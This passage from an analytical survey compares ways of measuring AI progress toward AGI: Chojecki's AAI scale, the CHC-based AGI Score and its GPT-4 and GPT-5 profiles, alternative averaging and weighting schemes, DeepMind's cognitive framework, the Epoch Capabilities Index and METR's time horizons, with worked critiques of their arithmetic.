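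Surveying staff might not be better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. If a laboratory's staff lead 100 projects and AI agents add 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 35 out of 135, or 26%, but the extra projects may not matter much. AI taking over 26 of the original 100 would be a much bigger change, particularly if these included the projects that determine what the next model looks like.

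Outside evidence supports the general direction, though not the exact figure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought AI itself was responsible for much of this. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

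The pace of work and AI's share of it are different quantities. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. If METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, the AL3 work probably contributes to the speedup too, or the work that Claude leads was delaying everything else.

The index measures how one company uses Claude, so it can change even if Claude doesn't. For example, a company would lower its score if it required its staff to direct every project closely. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

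### A scale with numeric gates

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes the Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale, which is meant not to depend on this kind of judgment. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by the energy they can use. Each level has a gate, a set of numerical conditions that a system must meet.

- AAI-0, fixed automation: a script that follows set steps and fails when its surroundings change slightly.
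- AAI-1, agentic language model: a model that can plan and use at least three tools, with at least 60% success when conditions change a little.
- AAI-2, self-improving AI: a system that gets better in at least one domain through its own changes.
- AAI-3, "baby AGI": a system that improves in several domains, remembers a project for at least 30 days, and finds and adopts a new kind of tool.
- AAI-4, full AGI: a system that matches human professionals in every family of tasks and continues to improve itself.

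Chojecki also defines an AAI-5, superintelligence, at which a system outperforms teams of experts.

The gates use scores between 0 and 1 on ten qualities: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of predictions, and output for the money. A weighted geometric mean combines them into a single index, which is lower when the scores are uneven. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1). A zero on any quality that carries weight makes the whole index zero.

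Systems at the bottom of the scale, AAI-0 and AAI-1, have a self-revision score of zero by definition, so their index is also zero. The index therefore can't distinguish a simple script from a language model that plans and uses tools.

To qualify for AAI-2, a system must meet three main conditions. It must improve itself at a positive rate in at least one domain for seven days in a row, with the rate measured as the gain in the index per unit of resources used. Its self-revision score must be above zero, with a record of what it changed. It must also keep at least 80% of its index for seven days while websites and software change around it and nobody repairs it. In addition, the system must reach minimum scores for the other qualities, such as 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for generality.

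The method for measuring self-revision is good. Testers compare the system with a frozen copy of itself, so they don't credit it with gains that come from elsewhere. In Chojecki's example, a system improves from 0.78 to 0.84 after revising itself, while the frozen copy goes from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the 0.06 counts. Testers also undo the change to see whether the gain disappears.

The thresholds are harder to defend. Any improvement that testers can distinguish from chance is enough, so a trivial gain in one domain would qualify. A system could also lose a fifth of its ability in a week and still pass the maintenance condition. At that rate it would have only 41% left after four weeks, and most people would not say that such a system maintains itself.

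Chojecki places AGI at AAI-4, so the gate for that level matters more. It requires at least 0.9 for planning and 0.7 for coordination, professional-level performance across all families of tasks, a cost competitive with teams of experts, and a sustained rate of self-improvement in all domains. But the generality threshold in his table is 0.90, which is hard to reconcile with "all". He therefore gives two answers to the question of how many tasks a general system must do, which Morris and colleagues left open.

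A threshold of 0.9 sounds exact, but its meaning depends on two reference points that the testers choose. They set a lower one, such as a well-tuned language model, and an upper one, such as a team of experts, and the score is how far the system has got from one to the other:

score = (raw result − lower point) / (upper point − lower point)

Suppose a system's raw planning result is 0.75 and the lower point is 0.2. If the upper point is 0.8, the score is 0.55 / 0.6, or about 0.92, and the system passes. If the testers use a stronger team as the comparison and the upper point rises to 0.9, the score is 0.55 / 0.7, or about 0.79, and the system fails. Chojecki asks testers to publish both points and keep them fixed for a period. This makes results comparable within that period but doesn't establish which points are right.

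The coordination score is also flawed because it gives zero to a system that does every task perfectly by itself. The score measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a system gains by working as several agents instead of one. A system that scores 0.6 alone and 0.88 as a team has gained 0.28 of a possible 0.4, a raw result of 0.7. A perfect system has no room left to gain, so its coordination score is zero, which makes it fail the gate for AGI and reduces its index to zero.

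The self-improvement condition has a similar problem because the index can't go above 1. If the required rate is 0.01 per unit of resources, a system at 0.95 can sustain it for at most five more units. Chojecki recognizes that gains shrink near the top and describes a rescaled version, but he keeps the original gates. He also doesn't specify the required rate, which must be set in advance for each audit.

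These faults don't make numeric gates a bad idea. We can find them only because Chojecki wrote the conditions down, whereas OpenAI's "systems that can take actions" is too vague to fail in such specific ways. But his thresholds are defaults that each field may tighten, and his experiments use synthetic data. To justify a threshold of 0.9 over 0.8, someone would have to test real systems and show that those above 0.9 can do something important that those below it can't.

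Chojecki also offers a proof that a system at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 in a finite time. It assumes, among other things, that every score below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate. A score of 0.5 that rises by at least 0.01 per unit of resources must reach 0.9 within 40 units. People disagree about whether real systems keep improving like this or get stuck, and the proof assumes without argument that they keep improving.

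Sixteen days after the first paper, Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* redefined the levels without using numbers in the definitions, and AAI-2 became the label for broadly capable assistants with moderate autonomy and short memories. A good assistant that can't improve itself could therefore be at AAI-1 under the November definitions and at AAI-2 under the December ones.

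## Scores built from human mental abilities

The DeepMind grid and OpenAI's ladder don't list the tasks a general system must be able to do. Psychologists have been drawing up such lists for people for over a century, and some AI researchers have borrowed them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an overall AGI Score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

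### How the AGI Score works

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a long list of digits are usually also good at repeating it backwards, both tests probably measure the same ability. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers: dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor (g) at the top. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, although it has critics.

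Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the middle layer and many of their tests on the bottom one. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, which they split among its tests. They weighted the domains equally because they didn't want to guess which abilities matter most in an AI. People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on many other tests, but this may not hold for machines.

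The AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. The paper describes tasks, gives examples and often sets a pass mark on an existing benchmark. The pass marks take very different forms:

- Commonsense (2 points): the system must exceed 85% on a test of everyday physics and 80% on a test of ordinary moral judgment. There is no partial credit.
- Science (2 points): a top grade in the American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for college credit, earns one point per subject. Two subjects out of physics, chemistry and biology are enough, and a third adds nothing.
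- Induction (4 points): the system completes visual patterns known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, once from pictures and once from descriptions in words. Each version earns nothing below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th.
- Avoiding made-up answers (4 points): the system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web.
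- Long-term memory storage (10 points): the tester gives the system something to remember, such as a story, a face or a working procedure. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester asks about it in a new session.

Passing a benchmark usually doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested, since its developer may have trained it on the same questions. Graders should reword the questions or use similar ones, and they can switch to better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could give the same system different AGI Scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Relying on graders' judgment keeps the definition from going out of date with its benchmarks, but it also means that a small difference between two graders' scores means very little.

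Because of its pass marks, the score also misses a lot of progress. To earn the two visual reasoning points, a system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of them is SPACE, which tests spatial skills such as rotating a shape in one's head. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 43.8% on part of SPACE and GPT-5 got 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. Khoja is one of the AGI Score's creators. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people on that part of the test, but still received zero points for visual reasoning.

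The same thing happens with made-up answers. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions. A successor that cut this to 6% would gain no points, while one that cut it to 4% would gain four. Equal steps in the AGI Score therefore don't represent equal steps in ability, which means it isn't an interval scale, even though it looks much more exact than a level from 1 to 5.

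The score in each domain is capped. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proved important new theorems would score no higher there. The cap makes sense for a test of AGI, where the standard is an educated person, but it means the AGI Score can't measure progress from AGI to ASI.

### The two published profiles

The table gives the points out of 10 for each domain, with the losses that make up GPT-5's missing 43 points.

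| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to rules that change without warning |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of the marks for sound, most of those for images and video, half of those for linking different kinds of input |
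| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All of the marks for avoiding made-up answers, a third of those for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning a complicated scene, half of perception, a third of generating images and video |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment, part of voice quality |
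| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged" because it combines very high and very low results. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from tests that involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning together.

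Because the ten domains overlap, vision counts for a good deal more of the AGI Score than its official 10%. Working memory includes four points for images and video, and half of the induction points depend on seeing a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on pattern puzzles when they received them as text, and conclude that the remaining problem on these puzzles is probably perception rather than reasoning. If they are right, weak visual perception would account for five of the six points GPT-5 is missing in visual processing (the other is for generating images and video), three in working memory and probably two in reasoning. Together, these are nearly a quarter of all its missing points.

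The score for long-term memory storage is zero because developers usually fix a language model's internal settings at the end of training, so using the model doesn't change them. Within one session, a model can work with everything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but the next session starts without any of it. People get around this by feeding in old conversations or whole collections of documents again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong working memory stands in for the missing long-term memory. It takes a lot of computation, and they don't expect it to work for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

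In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a 2025 result and doesn't cover the systems of 2026. When they published the score, they thought 100% was unlikely within a year. Khoja personally estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay he wrote with Hiscott, Khoja says newer models have made him more confident in this forecast, but he doesn't give those models a score.

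### Can one ability make up for another?

Adding up points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in any other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% without being able to store any new memories. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison is a good argument against their own total score, since an engine without a fuel pump won't run, however good its other parts are.

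Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the domains. He uses the power mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. If s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores in n domains, each from 0 to 100, the power mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how far high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1, the overall score is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls toward minus infinity, the overall score approaches the lowest individual score.

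GPT-5's scores on this scale, in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0, as in Chojecki's index. The next table shows the effect of changing only the memory storage score.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 58 | 48.5 | 37.0 |
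| 30 | 60 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| 100 | 67 | 61.1 | 55.4 |

Raising memory storage from 0 to 10 adds one point to the arithmetic mean, the same as raising general knowledge from 90 to 100. This seems far too little, because a system that can begin to learn from its work is a different kind of tool from one that can't. By contrast, few people would notice if GPT-5 knew a little more about popular music.

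The geometric mean has the opposite fault. It jumps by 48.5 points for the first small improvement in memory and rises by only 12.6 more if the system's memory then becomes perfect. Several of the memory tests are worth one AGI point each, so passing just one, such as recalling the plot of a short story, would be enough for the whole jump. A model that narrowly missed every pass mark for memory would get the same zero as a model with no memory at all, and its geometric mean would also be 0.

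Both averages also depend on how the researchers divide mental ability into domains. Some versions of CHC theory treat storing and retrieving memories as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. Merging the two would replace GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 with their average, 20, and leave nine domains. The arithmetic mean would then rise from 57 to 61.1 and the geometric mean from 0 to 53.6, with no change in GPT-5 itself. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean would therefore need a strong reason for each boundary between domains.

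Fourati recognizes that the strict averages are too harsh and the lenient ones too generous. His solution is to take the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. A system that scores equally in every domain gets the same result as before, because all power means of equal numbers are the same. The more uneven a system's scores are, the more points it loses.

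A single zero score makes the power mean zero whenever the exponent is negative, which is half of the range from −1 to 1. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and a true zero in the tenth would therefore get only about 36, compared with an arithmetic mean of 90. That seems defensible if the missing ability is memory storage, but it would be too low if the missing ability is hearing, because a deaf person with otherwise excellent abilities is a general intelligence.

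To keep the formula from breaking down on zeros, Fourati replaces each one with one millionth. His table therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, although the true value is 0. A replacement a thousand times smaller would cut that mean in half. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice. It comes to about 22 instead of 24 with true zeros and the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which has a total one point lower than the 58 Fourati starts from.

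As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 57% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on it. Likewise, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions. They could have raised GPT-5's score from 18% to 57% by including easier puzzles, so agreement between two such percentages doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

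Fourati's curve of Mₚ is more useful than the single number he derives from it. The curve shows how much a system's score depends on letting strong abilities compensate for weak ones, and readers who think that compensation should count can use the score at the right-hand end. But the ten original scores contain all the information in the curve and more, and Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend publishing them alongside the total.

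### Unequal weights and repeated tests

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and to testing each system only once. His alternative borrows the "homeostatic property cluster" from the philosophy of science, meaning a set of properties that usually occur together because something keeps them together. Species are the standard example. Tigers share stripes, teeth and habits because they share ancestors and breed with each other, though an individual tiger may lack one of these features. Reynolds thinks intelligence similarly consists of abilities and the mechanisms that preserve them when conditions get worse. A tired person with a poor working memory, for instance, can compensate by concentrating harder or relying on what they already know.

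On this view, an ability deserves more weight if the others depend on it. Reynolds compares a system that is fast but can't store memories with one that has knowledge but is slow. With equal weights, both systems lose the same number of points, even though the slow one can still learn and reason, given time, and the other can't build on its experience.

He proposes calculating the weight of each domain i from two numbers:

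wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

Here gᵢ is how closely the ability is tied to the general factor g in people, and sᵢ is an estimate of how much other abilities depend on that ability. Researchers scale each to add up to 1 across the domains. Reynolds would set λ between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the human data most of the weight, and publish the results for several values of λ.

Reynolds's sample weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. They raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 63.9, which is odd because his proposal starts from the complaint that the AGI Score rates systems without memory too highly. The score rises because he cuts the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7% and puts more weight on knowledge, mathematics and reading, where GPT-5 does very well. He calls the weights illustrative, but even a much larger weight for storage wouldn't solve the problem. If storage counted for 30%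 and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would still get 44, because a weighted average also lets strengths make up for a complete failure.

Human data are a doubtful guide to weighting AI abilities. They show which abilities go together in people, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because the same pattern may not hold in an AI. GPT-5, for example, gets perfect marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Reynolds agrees that measurements on AI systems would be better. Researchers could weaken one ability, see how far the others fall, and replace his starting weights with the results. The experiment would be worth doing because it would give the weights a meaning that neither the 10% nor the 7% has now.

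Reynolds also questions the value of a result that doesn't last. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning but only 30% on similar problems a day later. This is unlikely for a model with fixed internal settings, which doesn't get worse at reasoning overnight. A delay does matter for anything the model was supposed to learn, but the AGI Score already tests memory storage in a new session. It also bans web searches, another of the workarounds that worry Reynolds, when testing for made-up answers. His objection is stronger for the other domains, where the published scores don't show how a system handles unusual questions or a second attempt.

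He suggests three additional measures: whether the profile keeps its shape under changed conditions, whether the system retains what a tester has taught it, and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. For the profile, a tester calculates the correlation r between the original scores and those under each changed condition, combines these into an average, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

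profile stability = (1 + average r) / 2

A correlation measures only the shape of a profile, though, not the level of its scores. If a delay halved all ten of a system's scores, r would be 1 and the system would count as perfectly stable. Rank correlation and cosine similarity, which Reynolds suggests as checks, would also be 1. To show the decline, testers would have to report the drop in scores as well.

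### DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues use no weights or totals in the framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They also divide general intelligence into ten parts, which they call faculties, but they draw more widely on psychology and neuroscience instead of following CHC theory. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

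Unlike the AGI Score's list, this one treats learning and metacognition as separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues cover them only through tests in other domains. The list also differs in not treating mathematics or speed as separate faculties. Speed is excluded because it depends partly on hardware and internet connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it throughout.

Placing a system takes three steps. Testers first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues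 want each percentile to include an estimate of its uncertainty, because an AI's performance on the same task can vary widely between attempts.

The profile still requires some averaging. Memory, for example, covers facts, past events, learned skills and remembering to do something later, and a tester has to combine the results into one percentile. The dispute about strengths and weaknesses therefore recurs within each faculty, where readers are less likely to notice it.

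Burnell and colleagues also describe a milestone at which a system is above the human median in all ten faculties. This is stricter than matching at least half of the people in the sample, which is how they describe it, because most people are below the median in something. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities tend to go together in people, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would qualify. Like the strictest power mean, this milestone depends only on a system's weakest faculty.

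The two approaches would also treat the same product differently. Suppose an assistant saves notes about every conversation and reads them before the next one. Burnell and colleagues want to test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it remembers things, so the notes would count toward its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid external tools in their memory tests, so a grader would have to decide whether the notes are part of the system. Graders could easily disagree about whether the assistant scores zero for storage.

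Burnell and colleagues also warn that their own approach can measure the wrong ability. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They leave such cases to the designers of each test.

Their paper includes profiles of three invented systems but none of a real one. One reason is that much of the framework had no suitable tests yet. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that did exist were public, so models could have trained on them. They also admit that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's work in practice. The framework is a better plan for measuring AI against people than the AGI Score, but it was published without results like those Hendrycks and colleagues reported.

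### Compared with whom?

The AGI Score, DeepMind's cognitive framework and DeepMind's earlier grid each compare AI with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question. This choice can decide whether a system is above or below the human level. Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test, and testers give the same test to three groups of people.

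| Comparison group | Share of the group scoring below 60 | Position of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with upper secondary education | 85% | Far above the median |
| University graduates | 70% | Above the median |
| Working bookkeepers | 15% | Far below the median |

All three results are correct. It is easy to outperform people who have never learned the skill, as with translating Finnish into Japanese. This system would be at the 85th percentile for bookkeeping in the cognitive framework, but it would not reach Level 2 on the DeepMind grid. The last row is the relevant one for an employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper, while someone who wants help with their own accounts may care more about the first.

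The choice of comparison group matters less for basic abilities such as attention or recognizing faces, because nearly everyone has practiced them. A broad sample is reasonable there, and it would be hard to say who counts as skilled at recognizing faces. But Burnell and colleagues also include medical, legal and financial knowledge under memory, where a system could outperform nearly all of their sample and still know much less than a doctor or a lawyer.

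The AGI Score's "well-educated adult" is defined more by the pass marks of its tests than by any group of people, and those pass marks vary in difficulty. Some tests use ordinary human performance as the standard. In the fluency tests, for instance, a system has to list as many uses for a pencil in a minute as a typical well-educated adult could. Other standards are much higher. One is the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which often means outperforming about 80% of the students who take it, all of whom have just spent a year on the subject. Full marks in calculus require solving problems with several variables, which many university graduates have never studied.

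A real well-educated adult would probably score below 100%. Someone at the 70th percentile on both versions of the pattern test would lose two of the four points for induction. The memory tests include reproducing a phone number, a limerick or a short mathematical proof after two days, and naming at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words. Most adults would fail some of these. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree.

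This makes GPT-5's 57% harder to interpret. It is 43 points below the score of a person who passes every test, and such people may be very rare. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures of AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, and the criticism is justified here. If a sample of well-educated adults averaged 85% on the whole battery, GPT-5 would be 28 points behind them and would still have a zero for something they can all do.

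## Continuous measures without an AGI mark

The AGI Score ends at 100%, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon have no maximum and no level called AGI. A better model gets a higher number. Both measures are useful for comparing models over many years because they can keep rising after a model passes some human standard. However, neither can show how far a model is from AGI until someone decides which number counts as AGI.

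### How the ECI works

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because at first every model scores close to 0% and later every new model scores close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) solves this by joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for the ECI, with newer data and different units.

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

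score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, and a high score could mean either a strong model or an easy benchmark, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. If models X and Y were both tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, the program can compare X with Z without a shared test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model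 and benchmark.

The scores alone don't determine the numbers. Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

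The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 2.65 being 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Adding 100 to every model score and benchmark difficulty would put the two models at 101.60 and 102.65, only 1% apart. The gap would still be 1.05, and the formula uses such gaps to predict test scores. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it gives GPT-4 about 3% and GPT-5 about 65%. On an easier one, with a difficulty of 1 and the same slope, they would get 92% and nearly 100%. Gaps can also be compared with each other whatever the units, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

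Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which equal gaps in score would be equal amounts of capability. A model with a higher score is probably better, but a small rise in score could be a huge improvement in practice, and a large rise could be a small one. The ECI's method doesn't solve this problem. On any one benchmark, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, but that is because Ho and colleagues chose a curve with this property. A different curve could rank the models in much the same order and space them differently.

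A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. The score depends on the choice of benchmarks as well, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably favor mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, much as with the game-learning task in the ten-task example for the DeepMind grid.

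The method is better suited to measuring the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so a gap like the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5 takes about two years. The pace nearly doubled around April 2024. On the ECI itself, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them may not mean much. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*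 (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, calls this way of joining benchmarks a sound basis for extrapolating capability. It may be sound for extrapolating the score, which Ho and colleagues project will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. But they admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 means, let alone which tasks a model at that level could do.

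### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is easier to picture because it uses minutes and hours. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, with a limit on how long each run can continue, and checks suspicious runs for cheating.

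The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. The curve can be written as

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores of AI models.

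An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and halving the length of a task multiplies the agent's odds of success by 1.6. The odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 1.6 to 1 at four hours, about 2.6 to 1 at two hours and about 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so the agent's 80% horizon is about one hour.

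Real models show gaps of this size. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. METR corrected a calculation error in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

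The range of uncertainty is so wide because the test has few very long tasks, and the best models now succeed at most of the others. The point where the curve crosses 50% is then near or beyond the end of the data, so a few results can move it a long way. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it estimated at "at least" 16 hours, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Such a result is good evidence that a model is past the useful range of the test, but a poor guide to whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100.

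Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, since an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible cause, that METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks.

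Changing the tasks also changes the results. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, which again shows how wide those intervals are.

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of task length might not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can stay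 steady even when models improve quickly in some periods and barely improve in others.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. Its even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

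The tasks are also easier than most work of the same length. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. They need no knowledge of a particular company or project, so METR compares two hours on its tasks with two hours of a new employee's time.

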